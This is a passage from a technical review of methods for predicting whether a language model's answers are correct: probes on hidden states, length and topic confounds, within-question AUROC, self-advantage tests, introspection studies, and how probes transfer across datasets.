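A blind predictor can be much simpler than a sentence encoder. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of a programming task predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. The researchers also tried removing the part of each hidden-state dimension that varies linearly with prompt length. That controls for length, but a probe could still recognise the type of programming task.

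The length of the answer can be an even better guide to whether it is correct. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones and to vary more in length, and that simple length statistics often matched or beat more complicated detectors. Some of this may come from the grader. If a grader tends to mark long answers wrong, and a confidence score such as MSP falls with length, the score will match the grader's marks even where those marks are mistaken. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that any bias shared by the score and the grader shifts AUROC in a consistent direction, so a larger test set won't average it out.

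One remedy is to match right and wrong answers by length before scoring. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), which studies answers based on retrieved documents, sorted answers into length bins and balanced right and wrong answers within each bin. A classifier that used only length then scored between 0.500 and 0.530 across eight combinations of model and dataset, so length could no longer explain a high score.

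Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They ran two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems and recorded everything the models wrote while working on each problem (the reasoning trace). Their probe reads hidden states along the trace. They compared it with a classifier that uses eleven features of the written text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and the number of sentences. Before evaluating the probes, they decided that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best such classifier by at least 0.05.

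The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 with both models, while the text classifier reached 0.78 with the smaller model and 0.77 with the larger. The probe's lead was statistically clear but below the 0.05 margin. It would have exceeded that margin with both models against a plain logistic regression on the text classifier's eleven features, which scored only 0.755 and 0.738. A weak text baseline can therefore make a probe look better than it is.

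Adding the probe's score to the text features still raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the result doesn't show that the hidden states are redundant. The probe also kept AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 after Subhnil and colleagues removed the influence of trace length, problem difficulty and three other variables. Unlike sBERT, their text classifier reads what the model wrote, so it has plenty of information from the model and lacks only the hidden states.

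They also tried to find the step at which a trace goes irretrievably wrong, defined as the point from which almost no new continuation reaches the right answer. They compared trained probes with a length rule that always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. The rule is hard to beat because these steps usually come late, at a median of 70% to 75% of the way through. With the smaller model, a probe came within two steps of the correct one in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the length rule, and did worse than the rule in all ten runs. Averaging the probes from five runs beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training schemes. The labels are noisy because each rests on 4 to 16 continuations per step, and this noise might have obscured a better probe's advantage.

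Probes do better against surface features on factual questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on trace length, number of hesitations, token probabilities and the confidence the model states in words. On TriviaQA, this classifier reached 0.858 for Qwen3-14B and 0.770 for Ministral-3-8B, while a linear probe reached 0.948 and 0.919. Both leads are well above 0.05, but the surface features carry little information about the question's topic, so topic could still account for part of each lead.

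### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Comparing answers to the same question removes the effects of topic, wording and difficulty. The researcher samples several answers to each question, keeps the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and computes AUROC only over pairs from the same question. Suppose a model answers a question four times, and the two right answers score 0.8 and 0.6 while the two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5. Three of the four right-wrong pairs are in the correct order, so the within-question AUROC is 0.75. A predictor that uses only the question text gives all four answers the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

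Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the ordinary AUROC in the same way as the earlier formula for topics, but with every question as its own topic:

AUROC = λ × AUROC(within questions) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between questions),

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. Most datasets have one answer per question, which makes λ zero. The ordinary AUROC then contains no comparison between answers to the same question, however high it is.

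Even when several answers are sampled per question, AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99.05% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer came from different questions, on average over the models and datasets. A confidence score called the logit gap ranked the right answer higher in 80.1% of those pairs, but in only 58.3% of the pairs from the same question. The overall AUROC was 0.799, which hid the weak result within questions because so few pairs came from the same question.

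A predictor can also score well without distinguishing between tasks in the same benchmark. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a predictor that gave every task the average difficulty of its benchmark had an AUROC of 0.806 for predicting which tasks models would solve. Giving all tasks the same difficulty still resulted in an AUROC of 0.715, presumably because the prediction also depends on how strong each model is.

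Bulut applied the within-question test to claims that hidden states can show early in a reasoning trace whether the attempt will succeed. Reported AUROCs for such probes range from 0.79 to 0.95, sometimes using only the first four tokens. Bulut took 192,000 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score uses nothing from the attempt being scored, and its AUROC was 0.873. Bulut then rebuilt one published probe as closely as possible. After four tokens, its overall AUROC was 0.849, but its AUROC within problems was 0.496, which is chance.

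A probe trained across problems may never learn the smaller differences between attempts at the same problem. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) isolates these differences by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training. Bulut also trained a probe for comparing attempts at the same problem, and found a small average signal that came mostly from three problems on which the model seldom failed.

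Probes can find more information later in the reasoning trace. Xi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 questions from four factual datasets and read the hidden state after the reasoning, just before the final answer. They trained their probe only on TriviaQA.

| Dataset | Qwen3-14B, all answers | Qwen3-14B, same question | Ministral-3-8B, all answers | Ministral-3-8B, same question |
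|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.919 | 0.723 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.902 | 0.672 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.816 | 0.587 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.628 | 0.555 |

The probe beats chance at ranking answers to the same question on every dataset, so it contains some information about the individual answer. But counting how often each answer appeared among the ten samples did about as well. Over all four datasets, the within-question AUROC was 0.650 for the probe and 0.637 for the count on Qwen, and 0.637 and 0.669 on Ministral. The probe therefore helped little in choosing between answers. When Xi and colleagues drew 32 answers per TriviaQA question from Qwen and kept the one the probe scored highest, 77.8% were right, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote, although at least one of the 32 was right for 87.9% of the questions. So they use the probe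 to improve the confidence a model states, where its ECE matters more, rather than to pick answers.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a stronger signal on synthetic logic puzzles using Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for every token. Kirin's probe read the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Across 1,164 questions, simple facts about the question combined with token confidence predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. But given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. A fine-tuned language model that read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, so much of the signal is visible in the text. On grade-school mathematics, where the model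 was right 95% of the time, there was too little data to draw a conclusion.

A low within-question AUROC doesn't show that a probe relies on the question text. Whether a model has stored a fact is model-side information, but it is the same for every answer the model gives to that question. A probe that detected only stored facts, even perfectly, would give all those answers the same score, and its within-question AUROC would be 0.5. The calculation also excludes the 734 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions that Qwen got right every time or wrong every time, where a detector of stored knowledge would be most useful.

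The same limit applies to Bulut's baseline for DeepSeek-R1. The success rate of a model's other attempts at a problem depends on both how hard the problem is in general and how well that particular model can solve it. The baseline therefore shows that information about the single attempt isn't needed, but information about the model may still be.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used probes that read the hidden state after the question and before the first token of the answer, so they give every answer to the same question the same score. Trained on trivia, the probes still predicted success on other factual datasets and did better than baselines without access to the model's internals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect more than the quirks of one dataset. The probes could be detecting what the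 model has stored, or which questions are hard in general, since difficulty also carries over between datasets. Separating these explanations requires testing different models on the same questions.

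## Does a predictor know the model it judges, or only which questions are hard?

Kapoor and colleagues offer two explanations of how a predictor can learn so much from a few thousand graded answers. It may judge whether the answer fits the question, or it may recognise topics on which the model is often wrong. They compare the second possibility to an English speaker listening to a friend who dabbles in many languages. The listener doesn't understand a word, but recognises each language by its sound and looks up in a spreadsheet how often the friend makes mistakes in it. Learning the languages would take more work but give better predictions, because the listener could then hear the mistakes.

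The comparison leaves out a listener who speaks none of the languages but knows Alice well enough to hear when she is unsure. A predictor like this listener would use information from the model, and it could tell which facts the model knows even if it didn't know them itself.

### Three tests on LLaMA-2 and Mistral

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues ran three tests on LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B, models that are now a few generations old. In the first, they kept every training question and its correctness label but replaced the model's answer with a wrong option. Because a wrong answer could now be labeled "right", only the question could help predict the label. LoRA + Prompt, their strongest method, did about as well when trained on this data as a probe on the frozen model, but much worse than when trained on the real answers.

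The question alone therefore provides a large part of the signal, and the full predictor must also use the answer. The question-only part may come from recognizing the topic, but a fine-tuned LLaMA may also detect whether it has stored the fact, which would still help it on the altered data. The full predictor may compare the answer with facts it has stored, or it may rely on the answer's phrasing.

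They also trained classifiers on general-purpose sentence embeddings from sBERT and OpenAI. On open-ended MMLU questions, these did about as well as the frozen probe, while fine-tuning through the model did much better than either. The probe's score alone is therefore not evidence that it has access to LLaMA's or Mistral's private states. It may still have that access, since two predictors can reach the same AUROC using different information.

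In the last test, Mistral 7B predicted whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did. A good predictor therefore doesn't need access to the internals of the model it judges. However, Mistral is the stronger model and may have known more of the right answers, which would be quite different from relying on the topic of the question.

### Same labels, different predictor

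Kadavath and colleagues worried in 2022 that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is in general. To test this, they took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. One was pretrained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict whether it would answer TriviaQA questions correctly.

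On the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. The scores wouldn't differ this way if both classifiers measured only general difficulty. But each classifier was trained on its own model's results, so it could have learned that model's average accuracy by subject. For example, if B's web text had made it better at pop music, a classifier that recognized only the topic would also have given B higher scores on pop music questions.

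A second experiment removes this explanation by training both models on both sets of labels. A comparison in one direction isn't enough, because a predictor built on A may win just because A is the better model. Let S(A→B) be the AUROC of a predictor built on model A when it judges model B. Then

self-advantage = ½ × [S(A→A) − S(B→A) + S(B→B) − S(A→B)].

Any overall difference in skill between the two predictors cancels out, and so does any difference in how predictable the two models are.

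In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026), Xiao, Patil and colleagues ran the same kind of test on MMLU with newer models, using LoRA. Some of their predictors saw only the question and others also saw the model's full response.

| Models A and B | Predictor sees | A→A | B→A | B→B | A→B | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues' A and B | question | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.846 | +0.013 |
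| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | question | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.753 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | question | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.703 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | question | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.714 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | question and response | 0.838 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.875 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | question and response | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.804 | −0.014 |

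Kadavath and colleagues call their result mixed but encouraging, while Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. Their numbers are nearly the same. When predictors see only the question, the self-advantage is positive in all four rows but never above 0.013. Xiao and colleagues test on about 3,500 questions, which gives a single AUROC a sampling error of roughly 0.01, so no row is convincing alone. All these predictors beat chance by 0.2 or more, so the effect, if real, is tiny by comparison.

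Once the predictor also sees the response, the self-advantage turns slightly negative. A plausible reason is that a model that gives a wrong answer because of a false belief still has that belief when it judges the answer, while another model may not share it. Qwen2.5-72B is also more accurate on MMLU than Llama3-70B (83.5% against 78.3%), which helps it catch Llama's mistakes. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern without any fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.794 on its own answers and between 0.819 and 0.844 on those of four other models.

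### One predictor for many models

If a predictor gains so little from being built on the model it judges, it could learn from many models at once. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the graded MMLU answers of eight models, with the name of the answering model in the prompt, and called the result a Generalized Correctness Model. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on only one model's answers. They then removed parts of the input to see which ones the predictions depend on. The AUROCs below are for judging Llama3.1-8B.

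| Predictor sees | Trained on Llama3.1-8B's answers | Trained on eight models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |

None of these predictors reads Llama's hidden states, yet with the question alone they get more than halfway from chance to their best score. Adding the chosen letter lets Qwen judge that answer using knowledge of the subject from its own training. Adding the rest of the response raises the score by another 0.04 to 0.05, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to phrasing. Phrasing may explain only part of this gain, since responses to mathematics questions often include more than a thousand tokens of working, which a predictor could check for errors.

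Training on eight models raises the question-only score from 0.735 to 0.781, so questions that are hard for the other models tend to be hard for Llama too. Telling the predictor which model it is judging helps only slightly. When Xiao and colleagues removed the model's name from the version given only the letter, AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847. Accuracy fell further, from 78.9% to 76.3%, probably because the name indicates how often that model is right overall.

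The general predictor also worked on a model it was not trained on. On Phi-3-mini it reached 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers. Some of its lead comes from more training. When both kinds of predictor were trained until more training stopped helping, the gap on Llama3.1-8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018.

On TriviaQA, the predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 versus 0.895), but it was less well calibrated (ECE 0.105 versus 0.023). Knowing how hard each MMLU subject is would help little in ranking trivia answers, so this predictor must have learned something more general, most likely to check answers against Qwen's own knowledge.

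### Borrowed confidence

Xiao and colleagues' predictors all learned from graded answers, but one model's confidence can help predict whether another model's answers are correct without any such training. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023), Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar scored answers from GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time, using the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to its own answer to the same question. The two answers could differ, so the score did not assess GPT-4's answer itself.

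This surrogate score had an average AUROC of 0.657 on GPT-4's answers across 12 multiple-choice datasets, compared with about 0.65 for the confidence that GPT-4 stated in words. The gap was far larger for GPT-3.5, at 0.708 against 0.514. Stated confidence is a weak baseline because GPT-4 gave the same value, 0.9, for half of the questions. A mixture of the two scores reached 0.699 for GPT-4, so each contained information that the other lacked.

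Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the result to some questions being hard for both models. GPT-4's right and wrong answers correlated at 0.39 with those of Llama 2 70B, but at only 0.19 with those of the smaller Llama 2 13B, which was also a worse surrogate. Llama's probabilities involve no training on past results, so they can't reflect learned subject averages. They show that question difficulty is partly common to all models, and that a model's uncertainty can reveal it for individual questions. GPT-4 may still have had better information about itself, but nobody outside OpenAI could compare Llama's probabilities with GPT-4's own token probabilities.

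### Questions on which models disagree

When two models are right and wrong on mostly the same questions, a predictor of one model's correctness will also work fairly well for the other. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that this can hide a real advantage from using a model's own hidden states. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using hidden states at the last token of the question from either that model or another. Pairs of their three main models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

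On the full test sets, Gemma was the only model whose own hidden states predicted its results on factual questions better than other models' states did, by about 0.02. Gemma's states were also the best at predicting the other models' results, so this advantage may reflect better representations. Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. On factual questions, each of the three models' own states predicted its results better than any other model's states did. In a later comparison that added the larger Qwen3-32B, the gains on factual questions ranged from zero to 0.034 when averaged over layers, and reached 0.081 at the best layer. There was no consistent gain on mathematics.

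Testing only on questions where the models disagree favours a probe that reads the target model's own hidden states. If Gemma is right and Llama is wrong, any sign in Gemma's hidden state that Gemma will answer correctly is misleading for predicting Llama. The gains are therefore larger than a user would get on ordinary questions. They are still good evidence that a model's hidden states contain information specific to that model, because two probes that recognised only topic and general difficulty should do about equally well on these questions. Both probes were also trained on the same labels, so both could have learned the target model's average accuracy in each subject.

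The gain was near zero in the early layers and became reliable between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network. The topic can be read from the words and should be available early, but a model needs several layers to retrieve a fact, so this timing fits a gain that depends on stored facts. The lack of a gain in mathematics also fits, if difficulty there depends more on the structure of the problem than on which facts a model has stored.

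The signal is weak, however. On TriviaQA questions where the models disagreed, the probe on Gemma's own states scored only about 0.53 on average and 0.56 at the best layer, as calculated from the reported gains. Many of these questions are probably borderline for Gemma, but they are also the ones where knowing the model would help most.

A probe that reads the hidden state after the answer may pick up the model's self-judgement, meaning whether the model rates its own answer as correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated self-judgement from actual correctness by collecting cases where the two conflict, such as a wrong answer that the model rates as right. In four models of up to 14 billion parameters, Lu estimated a direction in the hidden states for each, using either mathematics or factual recall, and tested it on the other subject.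 The self-judgement direction transferred above chance both ways in every model, while the estimates for the correctness direction were all below chance. A probe can therefore use information about the model and still fail on confident errors, because it has learned to detect the model's mistaken self-judgement.

### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

These experiments are part of a wider dispute about whether language models have privileged access, meaning they can get information about themselves that an outside observer with the same training data can't. The most cited evidence for it comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned one model to predict simple properties of its own output, such as the second character, and a second model to predict the same properties of the first model's output. Llama 3.1 70B was right about itself 48.5%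 of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. The average self-advantage was about 15 percentage points. This measures accuracy rather than AUROC, but it is clearly much larger than any advantage in the correctness experiments.

A likely reason for the contrast is that correctness depends on the outside world. Binder and colleagues speculate that a model predicts its own behavior by internally working out its answer and then reading off the property in question. This would reveal the answer's second character but not whether the answer is true. At best, the model could also read off the probability it assigns to the answer. The advantage also disappeared on a task closer to everyday reliability, predicting whether Llama would give in when a user challenged its answer.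 Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

Even a large self-advantage doesn't have to come from introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that it could result from inherent differences between the two models. For example, a model may learn its own kind of behaviour more easily from examples, and averaging over both directions wouldn't cancel that. Later results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped to predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour and found no self-advantage.

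*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. Llama3-70B's P(True) fails this standard when it is applied to correctness. On Llama's own MMLU answers, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.584, while Xiao and colleagues' general predictor, with about a ninth as many parameters, reached 0.849. The predictor had an advantage, though, because it was trained on graded answers and P(True) was not.

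Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model can detect its own internal states. He added the activation pattern of a concept, such as text in capitals, to the model's hidden states and asked the model whether it detected anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. This is evidence that some self-reports depend on internal states, but a model that sometimes detects an added concept may still be unable to detect its own factual errors, such as a wrong date.

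### Is it a fault to use the topic?

Kapoor and colleagues call it a shortcut when a predictor judges a question by its subject. Xiao and colleagues think a predictor should mainly learn a model's past record, and compare this to how human forecasters track their own errors. Both views are reasonable because they concern different uses of the score.

A model's average accuracy on a subject helps predict whether its next answer will be right, as long as the model and the mix of questions stay the same. If a model has answered 30% of history questions correctly, 0.3 is a sensible starting estimate of its chance of getting the next one right. These averages are enough to decide which of two models should handle a subject.

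However, the subject average can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a subject. Suppose a model gives 100 chemistry answers, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 20. With only the subject average, the reviewer can do no better than picking at random, which finds four errors on average. If every error came from a fact the model had not stored, a perfect detector of missing knowledge could lead the reviewer to all 20. Someone who already knows that the model is weak in history also learns nothing from a predictor that only reflects that weakness.

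Ideally, a predictor would use both kinds of information. If evidence about the single question has the same strength in every subject, the two combine by multiplication:

odds of being right = odds for the subject × likelihood ratio of the evidence.

If a model answers 30% of history questions correctly, the odds that it is right on any one of them, given only the subject, are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If its hidden state also shows a sign of recall that is ten times as common when the model is right as when it is wrong, the odds rise to 4.3, a probability of 0.81. The model is then likely to be right despite its poor record in history. On a new dataset, one would need to replace only the subject odds, and the factor of ten would still apply.

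Ordinary training doesn't separate these two factors, and subject averages are usually easier to learn than the weak signal that Ashuach and colleagues found.

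## Do predictors trained on one dataset still work on another?

Learned confidence predictors usually keep part of their ranking ability on a new dataset. But when the new dataset is very different, they tend to rank short answers less accurately than the language model's own token probabilities do, and those need no training.

The early evidence was mixed. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on TriviaQA alone and found that it could still rank questions from other kinds of task to some extent, though its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuned predictors (2024) also worked on new subjects, a new answer format and questions that have no answer, but their probes on the frozen model failed when moved from multiple-choice to open answers. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024), Mahaut, Aina and colleagues trained a probe on LAMA T-REx and tested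 it on PopQA, which is a small change because both datasets consist of simple facts about how two things are related. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), by Orgad, Toker and colleagues, covered a wider range of tasks and found that probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills. On new datasets, these probes rarely beat scores that need no training.

These studies used different models, signals, baselines and test data, so a method that seemed to transfer well might have been better than the others or might have had an easier test.

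### One benchmark with five amounts of shift

Stacey and colleagues built the ProbeDrift benchmark to compare methods on the same tests. They trained more than 2,000 probes, most on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, under the five training conditions described earlier. When the test set is TriviaQA, for example, leave-one-out training uses 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, including SciQ, MMLU and three sets of summaries. Training on a single dataset from the same task uses MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions. The last two conditions use only summaries, one drawing on all three sets and the other only on SamSum, a set of summarised chats.

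The main grader is AlignScore, a small model that rates how well an answer agrees with the reference answer. The table gives PRR averaged over SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, three datasets with short answers. CoQA's questions are about a passage. The middle-layer and last-layer probes are SAPLMA networks that take as input the hidden state averaged over the answer's tokens. The uncertainty head is a small transformer that takes attention weights and token probabilities as input. HUQ-SATMD combines MSP with a trained score based on how far an answer's hidden states are from those of the training answers.

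| Score | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama, last-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Llama, uncertainty head | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Llama, HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
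| Llama, MSP (untrained) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, middle-layer probe | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Gemma, MSP (untrained) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With Llama, the middle-layer probe beats MSP by 0.06 on the dataset it was trained on and loses by at least 0.11 on every other dataset. With Gemma, it doesn't beat MSP even on its training dataset. Stacey and colleagues compared eleven trained methods with MSP on short answers, using two models and four kinds of shift, for a total of 88 comparisons. A trained method beat MSP in only one, the leave-one-out condition with Llama, where HUQ-SATMD scored 0.59 and MSP scored 0.57.

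HUQ-SATMD's score did not drop in the leave-one-out tests, but it scored −0.14 when trained on MedQuAD alone, which is worse than discarding answers at random. A study that used only leave-one-out tests would have missed this failure and concluded that the method was robust.

The middle-layer probe is still some way above chance after a large shift. It scores 0.35 on short answers to questions after training only on summaries, so at least some of what it learns isn't tied to one dataset or even one task. But a user who can compute MSP would gain little from the probe after such a shift, unless the two make different mistakes.

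Training on MedQuAD, nominally the same task, gave worse results than training on summaries, so the scores do not fall steadily from left to right. The difference was largest on CoQA, where the middle-layer probe scored 0.03 after training on MedQuAD and 0.33 after training on the three sets of summaries. MedQuAD's reference answers are often long passages, while the test answers are about two words long, so "same task" is a poor description of this shift. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions mix changes in length, subject and difficulty.

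Results also varied across test sets, which the averages don't show. In the leave-one-out condition, the middle-layer probe on Llama scored 0.57 on SciQ, almost the same as MSP's 0.58. On TriviaQA it fell from 0.74 to 0.48, well below MSP's 0.69. This may be because the leave-one-out mixture contains more data similar to SciQ than to TriviaQA.

Most of these figures come from a single training run. Stacey and colleagues repeated some of the runs with five random seeds on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The middle-layer probe's in-distribution average barely changed, from 0.59 to 0.58, but its average fell from 0.36 to 0.31 in the leave-one-out condition and from 0.30 to 0.22 after training on several datasets from the other task. The main results therefore probably slightly overstate how well this probe works under shift, and small differences such as 0.35 against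 0.32 are not meaningful.

Stacey and colleagues also propose a remedy, Hybrid Back-Off, which relies less on the probe the further an answer is from the training data. It weights the probe's and MSP's rankings equally for the answers closest to the training data, and uses MSP alone once an answer is further away than half of the training examples. HUQ-SATMD does roughly the reverse, using MSP for familiar answers and bringing in the trained score for unfamiliar ones, which may be why it collapsed. With Llama, Hybrid Back-Off scored 0.66 in-distribution and 0.61 in the leave-one-out condition, better than either the probe or MSP. In the other three conditions it scored 0.57, the same as MSP, because it was using MSP alone.

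### Long answers

ProbeDrift also has three test sets with longer answers, averaging 38 words: PubMedQA and two sets of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. On these sets, the middle-layer probe on Llama scores 0.32 without a shift and falls close to chance under every shift. The drop depends partly on which grader is used for the test answers. The next table shows results for the same probes, trained on AlignScore's grades, when either AlignScore or OpenAI's GPT-5 grades the test answers.

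| Test answers and grader | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, AlignScore | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short, GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Long, AlignScore | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long, GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The losses look smaller for both answer lengths when GPT-5 does the grading, but the long-answer scores are still poor and vary a lot between datasets. After training on one dataset from the other task, the probe scored 0.37 on PubMedQA and −0.19 on CNN/DailyMail, so the average of 0.08 is far from both scores. Scores on PubMedQA were higher when GPT-5 had also graded the training answers.

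It is unclear which grader is more accurate. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers by hand, without seeing the graders' scores, and checked how often each grader scored the same answer higher. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none, agreement on XSum was 0.32 for AlignScore (95% interval 0.04 to 0.56) and 0.52 for GPT-5 (0.30 to 0.74). The intervals are wide because there were so few pairs. A probe tested on the same dataset it was trained on can also benefit from learning patterns in a grader's scores that are specific to that dataset. It would lose this advantage on another dataset, even if everything it had learned about correctness still applied.

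MSP does not help with long answers, where it scored −0.01 with Llama and −0.10 with Gemma, and none of the other untrained scores averaged above 0.10. A user facing a new dataset has a good alternative to a probe for short answers, but ProbeDrift found no method, trained or untrained, that works for long ones.

### How earlier papers tested transfer

Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 papers on probes published since 2024 to see why earlier papers had reached different conclusions. Three had no out-of-distribution test. Of the other 13, about half tested only one kind of shift, and no two used the same combination of test datasets. Six did not compare their method with a score based on token probabilities, such as MSP. Eight did not compare it with a plain probe on a middle layer, the strongest simple probe in ProbeDrift.

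Seven of the 13 papers reported a method that beat, on average, every baseline they included, but none of the seven included both of those two baselines. Of the 13, only *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) included both, and its method did not beat all of its baselines. The seven methods may still be good, but each was tested without at least one baseline that could have beaten it.

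Another caution in the survey is that positive claims often rest on synthetic test data, but the pattern is weaker than this suggests. Only two of the seven papers with a positive result relied entirely on synthetic tests, compared with one of the other six.

Stacey and colleagues recommend that future studies include both baselines and test at least one near and one far shift. They also ask researchers to reuse the test sets of earlier papers instead of building new ones, cover both long and short answers, and report where their methods fail. The full benchmark took more than 10,000 GPU hours, so they offer a smaller version with three test datasets and two kinds of shift. Its scores differ from the full version's by less than 0.1 on average.

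### A change of answer format

In June 2026, Srey and colleagues tested how well linear probes transfer between datasets when given different input signals. They compared 19 signals, training a probe on each of seven question-answering datasets and testing it on the others. Three of the datasets have short free-text answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), two have yes-or-no answers (BoolQ and StrategyQA), and two are multiple-choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC). The AUROCs below are averages for Qwen3-8B.

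| Signal | New dataset, same answer format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, last token and last layer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Average probability of the top token | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The lookback ratio measures how much each answer token attends to the question compared with the answer so far. Internal variance consists of just three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the third is the token entropy.

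Probes on hidden states transfer well to new datasets when the answer format stays the same. When the format changes, their scores drop by 0.16 to 0.19, and the lookback ratio falls almost to chance. Internal variance loses almost nothing, but it starts from a lower score. Its advantage also isn't general, since the signals ranked in a substantially different order when Srey and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma-3-12B.

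Some of the simplest signals even seemed to improve on new data, but Srey and colleagues warn that this can be misleading. A linear probe on a single number mainly has to learn whether a high value means the answer is right or wrong, and for some numbers, what it learns depends on the training dataset. Two probes trained on different datasets can therefore rank the same test answers in nearly opposite orders. If a probe learns the wrong direction from the test dataset's own training data and the right one from another dataset, the change of dataset will seem to have helped. Two of the three numbers in internal variance have this problem when used alone, so its stability may also depend on which datasets are tested.

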